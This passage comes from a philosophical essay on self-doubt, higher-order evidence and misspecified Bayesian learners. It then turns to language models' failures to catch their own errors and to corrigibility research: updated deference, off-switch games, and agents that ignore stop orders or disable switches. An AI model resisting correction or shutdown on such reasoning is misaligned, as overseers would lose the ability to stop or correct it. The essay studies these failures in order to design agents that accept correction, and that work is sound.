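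This is a better account of who has reasoned well, but Ana can't use it. She thinks the evidence favours A, so if she tries to follow the rule, she will arrive at 0.6 in A, as she would under guess calibration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-doubt makes this objection and adds another. Evidential calibration holds people to what the medical evidence *actually* supports, but on reliability it holds them only to what they *expect* theirs to be. It is not obvious why the standards should differ.

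The rule also ignores how strong the medical evidence is. Whether that evidence alone would justify a credence of 0.7 or 0.99 in dose B, Anton ends up at 0.6. Sliwa and Horowitz defend this on the grounds that people on mushrooms should distrust their long calculations at least as much as their other opinions. If stronger evidence gave more protection from self-doubt, they should distrust their calculations least, since nothing supports a claim more strongly than a proof.

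An outsider who knows what the evidence supports can use evidential calibration to judge whether Ana's credence is right. Guess calibration is closer to advice that Ana could follow, but she can't use it to find out that she has picked the wrong dose.

### Deferring to an ideal reasoner

Another approach is to ask what a perfectly rational person would believe in the pilot's place. If you are certain that the rational credence in rain is 0.99, it would be strange to have a credence of 0.01. *Rational Reflection* extends this thought to people who are unsure what is rational. Let P be your credences and let P′ be any set of credences that might be the ideal one for someone in your situation. For every claim H,

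P(H | P′ is ideal) = P′(H)

For example, if you think it equally likely that the ideal credence in rain is 0.7 or 0.9, yours should be 0.8.

In *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, Elga (2013) shows that this rule can't be right if rational people may doubt their own rationality. In his example, ground control warns Bill, a perfectly rational pilot, that he will very probably have hypoxia in a minute. His air stays normal and his credences are ideal, but until he learns that his air is normal, he should be unsure whether they are.

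The conflict appears when H is the claim "P′ is ideal". The left side of the equation is then 1, because P′ is certain to be ideal on the supposition that it is. So P′ must also give H a credence of 1. The same goes for every set of credences you think might be ideal, so you would have to be certain that an ideal reasoner never doubts that it is ideal, which Bill's case shows is false.

Elga's amendment comes from thinking about experts. Suppose you are wondering which of several advisers is the true expert. On the supposition that it is Sherlock, you might think you should adopt Sherlock's credences. But Sherlock may not be sure that he is the expert, and you are supposing that he is, so you should adopt the credences he would have if he knew it too:

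P(H | P′ is ideal) = P′(H | P′ is ideal)

The difference shows up when you glance at a clock that has no numbers and whose minute hand jumps from one minute to the next. It reads 12:17, but your eyes can't separate neighbouring minutes. You reasonably give a credence of 0.33 each to 12:16, 12:17 and 12:18, and so 0.99 to the claim H that it is one of these three. Now ask whether 0.99 is the right credence in H:

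- If the time is 12:17, it is.
- If the time is 12:18, you ought to be spreading your credence over 12:17, 12:18 and 12:19. Only two of these fit H, so your credence in H should be 0.66.
- If the time is 12:16, it should be 0.66 for the same reason.

The average is about 0.77, so under Rational Reflection you should lower your credence in H to 0.77. That would be a mistake, because if the ideal credence is 0.66, the time must be 12:16 or 12:18, and then H is true. Under Elga's version, you use this information and stay at 0.99.

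An optimist who is 99% confident that peace talks will succeed, but suspects that 66% would be more reasonable, can't defend himself this way. If 66% were the reasonable credence, that would not be evidence that the talks will succeed.

Anton's case works like the clock. He has a credence of 0.6 that the evidence favours B, in which case evidential calibration makes 0.6 the ideal credence in B. Otherwise the evidence favours A, and the ideal credence in B is 0.4. Rational Reflection would lower his credence in B below 0.6, because the average of the ideal credences is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Elga's version leaves it at 0.6, because B is certainly the right dose if 0.6 is ideal and certainly the wrong one if 0.4 is ideal, and Anton thinks the first case is 60% likely.

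Lasonen-Aarnio objects that the amended rule still assumes too much, since people who follow it can't doubt that conditionalization is rational. The rule also gives the pilot little practical help. It specifies how her views about the ideal credence should fit with her views about the fuel, but she still has to work out what the ideal credence might be when she may be short of oxygen.

### Believing what you think is irrational

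Anton stays at 0.6 while suspecting that this is too high. In a more extreme case, the pilot might remain almost certain that she has enough fuel while believing that her evidence probably doesn't justify that confidence. Philosophers call this *epistemic akrasia*, after the Greek word for acting against one's better judgement.

Several philosophers, including Lasonen-Aarnio, Weatherson and Allen Coates, have argued that the pilot can rationally draw a conclusion about her fuel from her instruments while also concluding from her altimeter that her reasoning may be unsound. This position, often called *level-splitting*, seems natural because the instruments are evidence about fuel and the altimeter is evidence about her mind. It uses all the evidence without bracketing any of it. Weatherson and Coates add that a rule of reasoning still applies to someone who has evidence that she hasn't followed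 it.

Sophie Horowitz argues that it has absurd consequences. Suppose Anton follows it for ten patients in a row. His reasoning is in fact sound, so each time he becomes highly confident of the right dose, while still thinking that his evidence supports only about 60% of his choices. He then counts ten right answers out of ten. With a 60% success rate, he would have only about a 0.6% chance of getting all ten right, so he concludes that the mushrooms can't have affected him.

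But Anton has compared his answers only with his own opinions. Using a source's own verdicts to show that the source is reliable is called *bootstrapping*. The second bookkeeper could use the same kind of argument to conclude that her record is perfect. Under evidential calibration, Anton's credence that each dose is right is 0.6, so he expects about six of the ten to be right and has no remarkable record to explain.

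The pilot could reason even more strangely. Suppose she thinks her evidence points to too little fuel, and that she believes there is enough only because of hypoxia. If she is still sure there is enough, she should conclude that the hypoxia was lucky, because without it she would have reached a false conclusion.

Level-splitters can point out that bootstrapping is a problem for other theories too. If a reliable sense can justify beliefs without any evidence of its reliability, someone can use those beliefs to build up a track record for it. But defenders of such theories can say that evidence of *un*reliability removes the justification, which would stop Anton at the first patient. Level-splitters can't say this, because they deny that evidence about Anton's reasoning should affect his confidence in the dose.

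Horowitz thinks akrasia isn't irrational when a person has reason to expect that the rational belief will not be accurate, as with the clock. Weatherson and others think this exception is too narrow.

Christensen gives a simpler example. Dara is a student whose professors all teach that only deductive arguments can make a belief rational. They are recognised experts with sophisticated arguments, so he reasonably believes them. He also believes that his sandwich won't poison him, because no sandwich ever has. That argument isn't deductive, so he concludes that his belief is irrational. Even so, he should eat the sandwich. His professors never denied that such beliefs are usually true, so on their theory, a belief's irrationality is no reason to expect it to be false.

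Dara's theory of rationality is false, and in a sense it has to be. If it is ever rational to believe "p, but it is irrational for me to believe p", then it is rational to believe p, and the second half of the sentence is false. This kind of akrasia is therefore possible only when misleading evidence has given someone a false belief about rationality.

### Doubting the rule of self-doubt

The claim that the pilot should lower her confidence is controversial. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, uses the name *Modest Believing* for the general principle that rational confidence reflects evidence of one's own fallibility. Philosophers as able as its defenders reject it, and philosophers are not very good at finding the truth about such questions. So if Modest Believing is true, nobody should be very confident of it.

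Modest Believing also seems to make contradictory demands. Modini, a beginning student, has a credence of 0.95 in one answer to a disputed puzzle about rational choice. She learns that over 20% of experts favour the rival answer and, out of modesty, lowers her credence to 0.75. She then meets some senior students who hold a theory called *Authentic Believing*, which says that rational people trust their own judgement and ignore evidence of their fallibility. She has good reason to think they know more about rationality than she does, so, again out of modesty, she accepts their theory. If she had to believe whatever she considers rational, she would have to return to 0.95. Modest Believing would then require both 0.75 and 0.95.

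In 2010 Elga proposed exempting the rule from itself. A rational person would be modest about nearly everything but remain fully confident in the rule, whatever the experts said. Elga argued that the exemption isn't arbitrary because any version of the rule without it would be inconsistent. Christensen finds the exemption hard to reconcile with the reasons for being modest in the first place. Philosophers arrive at theories of rationality by the same kind of thinking they use for other disputed questions, and that thinking is no more reliable when applied to rationality.

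Elga drew on a demand that David Lewis made in 1971. Lewis called a method of forming beliefs *immodest* if it estimates that it is at least as accurate as any rival, and held that adopting any other kind would be unreasonable. This demand doesn't support the exemption, though it may seem to, because it concerns accuracy and doesn't require a method to recommend confidence that the method is *rational*.

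Modini can therefore meet it without an exemption. She accepts Authentic Believing, so she thinks her credence of 0.75 is irrational. But she also thinks that ignoring her own fallibility would make her beliefs less accurate, and she values accuracy more than rationality. She can therefore stay at 0.75 without contradiction. Several philosophers, including Christensen in earlier work, have defended akrasia on these grounds.

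Christensen now argues that the defence fails, because it depends on how one measures the accuracy of a credence. Score a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. One could measure inaccuracy by the distance between the credence and this score, or by the square of the distance, which is the *Brier score*. Someone with a credence of 0.75 expects the distance for that credence to be 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

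| Expected inaccuracy | Credence of 0.75 | Credence of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.375 | 0.275 |
| Brier score | 0.1875 | 0.2275 |

Modini should expect 0.75 to be more accurate than 0.95 if she measures accuracy by the Brier score, and less accurate if she measures it by simple distance. Most philosophers who work on this prefer the Brier score, but the choice of measure is controversial, and Modest Believing applies to it as it does to any other question.

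Christensen therefore imagines another student, Armod, whose story is the same except that the senior students have also convinced him that simple distance is the right measure of accuracy. Armod considers his credence of 0.75 both irrational and less accurate than 0.95 would be, so he can't say that he would rather be right than rational.

He is still right to stay at 0.75. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The right credence in heads is obviously 0.6, even for someone who measures inaccuracy by distance and so expects a credence of 1 to be more accurate (an expected distance of 0.4 against 0.48). Most people have never heard of the Brier score, yet they respond sensibly to coins and to warnings about hypoxia.

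Christensen concludes that akrasia can be rational, but not because the believer expects her own credences to be more accurate than the ones she considers rational. The explanation is that evidence of irrationality usually comes with evidence of unreliable thinking. A pilot who learns that she may have hypoxia learns that thinking like hers often leads to false conclusions, which would be a reason to lower her confidence even if she had no concept of rationality. Armod, by contrast, has learned only that his credence fails to be "authentic", which has no bearing on the puzzle.

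This also explains why Anton's bootstrapping is irrational and Dara's lunch is not, without a general ban on akrasia. But it will convince only people who already think Armod should have been modest. Someone who holds that rational people must follow their own theory of rationality will say Armod's credences don't fit together, and count this against Modest Believing.

Armod can keep following a good rule after he stops believing in it because, as Carroll's Tortoise showed, a rule of inference is not just another premise. For the same reason, someone can keep following a bad rule after she stops believing in it. If she has always ignored evidence of her own fallibility and then reads Christensen and is persuaded, her belief about rationality changes, but she may go on reasoning exactly as before.

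## An agent whose rule for learning is broken

A simple example with a coin shows how much difference a bad rule of reasoning can make.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and the true rate is 80%. One agent starts with a credence of only 1% in the true rate but updates correctly. A head is four times as likely if the rate is 80% as if it is 20%, so each head multiplies the agent's odds on 80% by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. Eight heads and two tails multiply the odds by 4⁶, or 4,096, which raises them from 1:99 to about 41:1, a credence of nearly 98%.

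Another agent, the inverter, starts at 50%, much closer to the truth, but it inverts every update, dividing its odds where it should multiply them. The same ten tosses take it from even odds to 1 to 4,096, a credence of about 0.02%. More tosses move the inverter even further from the truth, although they correct the false belief of the agent that updates correctly.

### Asking the broken rule about itself

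Suppose the inverter gives 10% credence to the hypothesis "my updating is inverted". An engineer who has read its code then reports the fault. Such a report is ten times as likely if the fault exists as if it doesn't. An agent with a sound rule would move from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 10 to 9, or about 53%. The inverter moves to 1 to 90, or about 1%, and a second report of the same strength takes it to about 0.1%. The engineer could raise its credence in the fault by sending false evidence that its updating is fine, but only an engineer who already knew about the fault would think of doing that.

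An outsider may be no help in correcting such an agent, because another inverter would also dismiss the engineer's report. But a check inside the agent may work. Suppose the inverter predicts each toss and counts its failures. It soon becomes sure that the coin favours tails, so it keeps predicting tails and gets about 80 of the next 100 tosses wrong. If it were right about the coin, it should expect about 20 failures, give or take 4. Counting involves no updating, so the fault doesn't affect the count.

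If the agent uses its usual rule to treat the 80 failures as evidence about its updating, though, it will invert that evidence too and become surer that it has no fault. It therefore needs a separate instruction, such as "if more than half of your last hundred predictions fail, invert your odds and update the other way from now on". Since the inverter started at even odds, inverting them now would immediately give it the credence a sound agent would have reached.

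Such an instruction can also make an agent invert a sound rule. Suppose an agent with a sound rule has watched a hundred tosses of the coin, and someone then swaps it for one that favours tails. The agent needs about a hundred more tosses to change its mind, and most of its predictions fail in the meantime, which would trigger the instruction. It might be safer for the agent to stop and call a human overseer, who could find out whether the rule was broken or the coin had changed.

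### When the truth is not on the list

A learner can also apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still go wrong because none of its hypotheses is true, like the gambler who had never thought of two-headed coins. Statisticians call its model *misspecified*.

An agent can update correctly and still become practically certain of something false. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 80% of the time or 20% of the time, and starts at even odds. If the coin really lands heads 60% of the time, then after 60 heads and 40 tails the agent's odds in favour of the 80% hypothesis are 4²⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one.

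In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out where such learners end up. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, explain the result using a measure of how far each hypothesis θ is from the truth. At each observation, take the logarithm of the probability that the true process gave to what happened, divided by the probability that θ gave it. The long-run average of this quantity is d(θ). It is 0 if θ predicts exactly as the truth does, and otherwise positive. Let d* be the smallest value on the learner's list. After n observations, the learner's credence in θ is roughly proportional to

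p(θ) × e^(−n(d(θ) − d*))

where p(θ) is its prior credence. Every hypothesis except the closest one therefore fades away exponentially. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, d is about 0.10 for the 80% hypothesis and 0.38 for the 20% hypothesis. The gap of 0.28 per toss produces the trillion-to-one odds after a hundred tosses.

Gelman and Shalizi point out that the closest hypothesis on the list can still give badly wrong values for the quantities a scientist cares about, and may not even give the best predictions available.

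If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the learner may never settle on one. Abram Demski's favourite example, in *Reflective Bayesianism*, is a fair coin watched by an agent that thinks the chance of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them, so the odds depend only on how many more heads than tails have come up. That difference wanders up and down without limit. After 10,000 tosses it is typically around 100 either way, and there is about a 94% chance that the agent is more than 99% sure of one of its two false hypotheses. If it keeps watching, it will keep switching from being sure of one to being sure of the other.

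Neither agent gets a warning from its own updating, because conditionalization only compares the hypotheses on the list with one another. If the 80% hypothesis were true, the chance of 60 or fewer heads in 100 tosses would be about 4 in a million. That ought to be alarming, but 60 heads are about a trillion times less likely under the 20% hypothesis than under the 80% hypothesis, and only that ratio affects the agent's credences.

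A theorem can also give the agent false confidence. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under fairly mild conditions, a Bayesian learner gives probability 1 to eventually reaching the truth. One condition is that the learner's prior includes the truth. Gelman and Shalizi note that a learner whose prior leaves out the truth still thinks the theorem applies to it, and gives probability 0 to the data that would mislead it. A logical inductor with a false axiom is in much the same position, since it passes all its own tests.

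An obvious remedy is to add the hypothesis "none of the above". But to update its credence in that hypothesis, the agent must know how probable 60 heads in 100 tosses would be if the hypothesis were true, and "none of the above" doesn't specify that. The agent could interpret it as "the coin has some fixed bias, and every bias is equally likely". Suppose the agent gives this hypothesis a credence of 1% and splits the rest evenly between the hypotheses that the chance of heads is 80% and that it is 20%. After 60 heads and 40 tails, its credence in the new hypothesis is about 99%.

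This works well for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, but only because "none of the above" has become another definite hypothesis, and that hypothesis also leaves out possibilities. If the coin strictly alternated between heads and tails, for example, the agent would become sure that the coin was an ordinary fair one. Gelman and Shalizi add that the probability the catch-all gives to the data can greatly change the credence in every other hypothesis, so adding it isn't a small technical adjustment.

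### Rejecting a model without a replacement

Gelman and Shalizi compare the Bayesian learner to an employee whose employer can't fully supervise it. The learner is certain that one of its hypotheses is exactly true. The scientist who uses it is not, and in social science she can usually be sure that all of them are false. She therefore needs a way of finding out whether the learner's conclusions are any good, which they call *model checking*:

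1. Fit the model to the data by ordinary Bayesian updating.
2. Use the fitted model to simulate many new sets of data.
3. Choose some feature of the data and see whether its real value would be unusual among the simulated ones.

In the coin example, the fitted model assigns almost all its probability to the 80% hypothesis, so nearly all its simulated runs of 100 tosses contain between 70 and 90 heads. The real run contains 60. The scientist can therefore reject the model, even though the odds favour its leading hypothesis by a trillion to one and she has no replacement for the model. Similarly, physicists at the start of the twentieth century could tell that Newtonian physics had serious problems before they had relativity or quantum mechanics.

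All the probabilities in this check come from the model, but the decision to give up the whole list of hypotheses lies outside Bayesian updating.

Gelman and Shalizi describe how this worked in a study of American voters. Gelman's team began with a model in which higher income made people more likely to vote Republican, to the same degree in every state. When they plotted the fitted curves against the survey answers, the two didn't match. The team then let the effect of income vary by state, and found a much larger voting gap between rich and poor people in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

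Other Bayesians object that anyone willing to entertain another model should put it on the list from the start. Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody could list every model that might be right, or work with the list if they did. This is a good reply, but model checking has a related limitation, because someone has to choose which feature to check. If a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, a fair-coin model passes a check on the number of heads but fails badly on the number of switches. There are 99 switches in 100 tosses, and a fair coin would average about 50, but the scientist has to think of counting them.

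### What a Bayesian must believe to trust updating

Demski distinguishes between a *simple* Bayesian, who just updates by Bayes' rule, and a *reflective* Bayesian, who also believes that this is the right way to reason. That belief requires assumptions beyond Bayes' rule, and Demski argues that people often make them without noticing.

An agent can sometimes improve its credences by computing, contrary to the claim that nobody can improve on their own credences without observing something new. Suppose the agent's task depends on the prime factors of a large number. It can trust a reliable factoring program more than its own guesses, and may prefer to adopt whatever the program outputs. Running the program involves no new observation of the world.

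Another assumption is that the truth is on the list, or at least that one hypothesis on the list is the best. The fair coin violates even the weaker assumption, since 1/3 and 2/3 are equally far from 1/2. The agent would do better to stop updating and hold each hypothesis at 50%, because it would then expect heads half the time. Adding "the coin is fair" to its list would be better still, but neither change is a Bayesian update.

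A reflective Bayesian may also assume that she is calibrated, or can easily become so. Demski thinks this assumption has some merit, because correcting one's confidence is often easier than inventing a new hypothesis. If the agent with the fair coin kept a record, it would see that heads came up about half the time both when its credence in heads was near 1/3 and when it was near 2/3. It could then move both credences towards 1/2 without ever considering the hypothesis that the coin is fair. But Demski also notes that staying calibrated is computationally hard in general. An agent can also be perfectly calibrated and still miss a pattern, as it would if it gave heads a credence of 1/2 on every toss of the strictly alternating coin.

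Demski concludes that a Bayesian reasoner does not necessarily want to remain one. But an agent whose credences cover only the two biased coins is certain that it will settle on one of them, so those credences give it no reason to stop updating. Any reason to stop has to come from something outside its model, such as the record of its predictions or a scientist watching it.

### Is a fault just one more fact?

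One might object that "my inference is faulty" is a statement about the world, true or false like any other, so an agent can give it a probability and update on evidence about it.

This works when the fault lies outside the reasoning that judges the evidence. Suppose an agent inverts its updates about coins but not about its own code. The engineer's report then raises the agent's credence in the fault from 10% to 53%, and a few more reports make it nearly certain. The agent can then work out what its credence about the coin should have been, turning odds of 1 to 4,096 into 4,096 to 1. Similarly, the pilot can read an altimeter without relying on the fuel calculation she has reason to doubt.

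An agent can learn that its rule for learning is broken even when the fault affects how it judges the evidence, provided the fault is mild. For example, an overly cautious agent might take the square root of the strength of all evidence, so that ten to one counts as only about 3.2 to one. The engineer's report that it is too cautious raises its credence in this fault from 10% to 26%, and a second report raises it to 53%. A sound agent would reach 53% after one report.

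The approach fails when the fault reverses the evidence, as it does for the inverter, or blocks it, as a prior of exactly 0 does. It also fails when the agent can't describe the fault precisely enough to work out what evidence to expect from it, as with "something is missing from my list". Even a correct credence in the fault has no effect unless the agent has a rule for acting on it, and Solovay's system E had no such rule.

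The objection is therefore right that an agent can represent a fault in its reasoning as a fact and give it a probability. But whether evidence moves that probability in the right direction depends on what the fault is.

### Language models and their own mistakes

Experiments on language models test whether a reasoner that can correct mistakes will correct its own. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, cites two findings from 2023. Models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. They could often repair an error if someone told them where it was, but they were bad at finding it.

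*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gave 14 open-source models the same errors in two places. In one version, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the model's own reply began with the wrong answer, and the model continued from there. The problems ranged from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. The models clearly had the knowledge to correct the errors, but for every 100 times they reached the right answer after an error by the user, they reached it only about 36 times on average after the same error in their own reply.

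Tsui traces this to the usual training examples, which almost never show a writer noticing a mistake and going back to correct it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89% of the gap, and training one model on 5,306 examples that included such corrections removed 76%. Models trained to reason at length before answering, as the strongest ones now are, showed little or no gap, and some did slightly better with their own errors. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) likewise found that reasoning models are about as good at noticing tampering in another model's reasoning as in their own.

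Tsui planted the errors, so the size of Tsui's gap doesn't show how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. When Tsui took errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

Theron had four fairly small models, none of them trained to reason at length, solve mathematics problems and state their confidence after each step. At the first wrong step, their average confidence was still between 95% and 99.9%. When Theron changed the stated confidence at that step to 10% and let the models continue, they corrected the error 4 to 23 percentage points more often than when the figure was 95%. But the same change at a correct step made them abandon good reasoning and cut their success rate by up to 23 points. Lowering the stated confidence therefore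 helped only at wrong steps, and the models' own confidence reports couldn't identify those steps.

A separate checker can catch an agent's mistakes if it is different enough from the agent. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had language models judge solutions to problems in logic, mathematics and general knowledge. They then calculated how much accuracy would improve if a solver kept trying until the checker approved its answer. The improvement was smallest when a model checked its own work and largest when the checker came from a different family of models. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted.

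A model can also contain information about its errors that doesn't appear in its reports. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal activity, and it separated correct from incorrect reasoning very well. Yet the models' stated confidence was almost the same for both, at 4.87 out of 5 for correct reasoning and 4.55 for incorrect. Four attempts to use the internal signal to fix the errors failed.

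If a model did use such a signal to decide which conclusions to keep, its explicit judgement of its own work might be less reliable than the signal. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) gives an example in which a reliable critic has questioned 1,000 conclusions, 100 of which rest on sound reasoning. The agent uses an internal signal to choose 140 of them to keep, and 95 of those are sound. Its self-assessment can't use the signal but is based on some other information, and it judges 920 of the 1,000 correctly. It rejects 101 of the 140 conclusions that the agent keeps, but 57 of those 101 are sound.

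A designer who looked only at the 920 correct judgements might let the self-assessment overrule the agent. The agent would then lose 57 sound conclusions to get rid of 44 unsound ones. Agolli grants that nobody has yet shown that a real system works this way, and recommends checking a conclusion further after a bad self-assessment instead of deleting it.

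## An agent built to accept correction from outside

The inverter misread every report of its own fault, so its safest remaining option was to stop and call a human overseer. This helps only if the agent then lets the overseer change it. An agent is *corrigible* if it lets its makers correct it or switch it off. Most goals give an agent a reason to resist, because it will usually achieve less of its current goal if someone stops it or gives it a different one.

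### Doubting the formula itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that a corrigible agent should think about itself as its programmers do. They regard it as incomplete and suspect that they made mistakes in building it. According to Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Hard problem of corrigibility*, if such an agent calculated that some drastic action had enormous value, it would treat the result as a possible sign of a mistake and ask the programmers before acting. It would ask even if it had predicted their answer, because the prediction might also be wrong.

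The simplest way to build in doubt is to give the agent a list of possible goals and a credence in each. Suppose a hospital wants an agent to look after patients well, but nobody can define "well". The designers list two candidates, low pain scores and high satisfaction ratings, and tell the agent that the staff's reactions are evidence about which is right. Neither is right. The agent starts by sedating everyone, which lowers the pain scores. When the staff protest, it shifts its credence to the ratings and starts pestering patients for high marks. If the staff protest again, its credence shifts back. No protest can convince it that both candidates are wrong, because it can only move credence between the goals on its list.

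Such an agent also has a reason to listen to people only while they know something it doesn't. Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would extract everything it could from its overseers, if necessary by taking them apart. It would then update by its own formula, do whatever scored best, and ignore any further objections. This is the problem of *updated deference*. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which presents later arguments from MIRI, adds that the agent could work out where its learning rule would eventually lead without waiting for the evidence, and ignore people who tried to tell it that they had got the rule wrong.

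The agent therefore needs to doubt the formula it uses to learn from people. Yudkowsky writes that this doubt "isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over". If the agent only assigned a probability to "my formula is wrong", it would need another formula to work out what followed, and the second formula could be wrong too. According to Arbital, this kind of possible error is hard to formalize.

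### A robot that gains by asking

Ordinary uncertainty can still give an agent some reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure how much she would value a certain action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either approves the action or switches the robot off.

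Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, a robot assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Not booking is worth 0.

- If Rob books without asking, the expected value is 10.
- If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. If she refuses, Rob does nothing. The expected value is 0.6 × 30 = 18.

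Asking gains 8, which is the loss that Alice's refusal prevents: a 40% chance of a booking worth −20 on average.

In general, let U be the value of the action to the human, and suppose she approves it exactly when U is at least 0. The robot's gain from asking, compared with the better of its other two options, is

Δ = min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

The first term is what the robot gains by asking instead of switching itself off, and the second is what it gains by asking instead of acting at once. Neither can be negative, so asking never makes things worse. If the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, it strictly prefers to ask, even when it is confident. For example, if Rob thinks the hotel's value is between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

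The argument depends on the human's choice being informative. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from her choice and have no reason to preserve the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it knows where to go and the toddler is a poor judge of driving. They conclude that designers have to give an agent the right amount of uncertainty, since too little makes it hard to correct and too much makes it of little use.

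They mention another limitation, which raises the issue of updated deference again. In their game, the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from her use of the switch. If it had other sources of information, it might do better to disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both how well calibrated the agent is and where it can get its information.

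### When the agent's model is wrong

Rob's gain of 0.5 is easy to lose. Suppose Rob thinks that Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, because she misspeaks or doesn't know what she wants. The expected value of asking and doing as she says is then

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

If ε is above about 1.2%, this is less than 40, and Rob books without asking. At 2%, Rob would expect to gain about 2.8 from booking even after Alice refuses. If she in fact never gives a misleading answer, Rob's slightly wrong estimate is enough to make it ignore her. Neth points out that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying the right goals, but they now have to specify the right prior, which is presumably just as hard.

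The guarantee can also fail because the agent doubts its own reasoning. I. J. Good published a proof in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average, provided the agent is certain it will update by conditionalization. Neth thinks an advanced agent probably wouldn't be certain of this, because exact conditionalization is computationally intractable and any physical machine can malfunction.

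Suppose Alice's answers are perfectly reliable, but Rob assigns probability q to inverting them when it updates, so that it would book if she refused and do nothing if she approved. If Rob decides after hearing her, the expected value is 40.5 − 41q, as before. With q above 1.2%, Rob would rather not hear the answer. But this doubt wouldn't matter if Alice's answer took effect without passing through Rob's updating. An agent that suspects its own reasoning may therefore have a reason to prefer an off switch that bypasses that reasoning over hearing a person's answer and then deciding for itself.

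The agent's goals can also be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an agent that can carry out a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows the risky plan's actual value. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the agent count the −50 as +54.

A faulty agent chooses the risky plan whatever the human says, because it values both outcomes above 1. It assumes that she usually gives the best order, but it misunderstands her goals and believes stopping is never best, so it treats an order to stop as one of her rare mistakes. In 5% of cases the agent is faulty and the plan is harmful, which lowers her average payoff across all cases by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2, so she loses on average, even if she can order a shutdown, because the agent is free to ignore the order.

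Carey then hard-wires the agent to obey an order to stop. The human can now ask for the safe plan and stop any agent that starts on the risky one. The human gets 1 from a sound agent and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates robots that infer a person's preferences from her orders. If she sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model is right, acting on her inferred preferences works better than blind obedience. But a robot whose model leaves out features she cares about disobeys too often and can do worse than a blindly obedient one. For instance, if the model allows only for people who always want more heat and people who always want less, the robot will never follow an order for the middle setting, because neither kind of person would want it.

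Even a correct model doesn't guarantee deference if the agent has information that the human lacks. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, but only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

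| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the human would sometimes want the assistant to act without asking her. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often.

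### Widening the model

Defenders of this approach can reply that most of these failures come from a bad model, which designers can broaden by adding features. In the simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than robots with the correct model, and in the long run they learned to serve the person just as well. Milli and colleagues also tried a trial period in which the robot obeys ten orders while checking whether its model fits them. If it doesn't, the robot keeps obeying. This improved the results when the model was missing features.

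A wide enough model also makes updated deference less alarming. If the agent's list of possible goals includes the true one and the agent updates properly, it will stop deferring only when it knows what people want. Its refusal to defer would then be good for them by their own standards.

But Carey objects that the agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Nobody can compute with all possible worlds and goals, so designers would have to use approximations, and those would need to be free of bugs. Carey also describes a fault that the trial period would miss. Suppose the agent's software gives the same label to a good action and a bad one. The human always chooses the good one, so the agent predicts the label perfectly and passes the trial. When it starts choosing for itself, it performs the bad one every time, so if the good action was to shut down, the agent will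 never shut down.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more general objection to *assistance games*, the family of models that includes the off-switch game. In these games, the agent is unsure which utility function a person has, but assumes that a utility function is the right way to represent what people want.

Recent work has made assistance games more practical without removing these assumptions. *AssistanceZero* (2025) shows that computers can solve complex assistance games, and finds that the best models of the human combine planning with imitation learning. But the agent still needs a model of the human, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) assumes that both players know the prior over goals. Adding goals to the agent's list helps if the right goal was missing, but not if the agent updates wrongly on a complete list.

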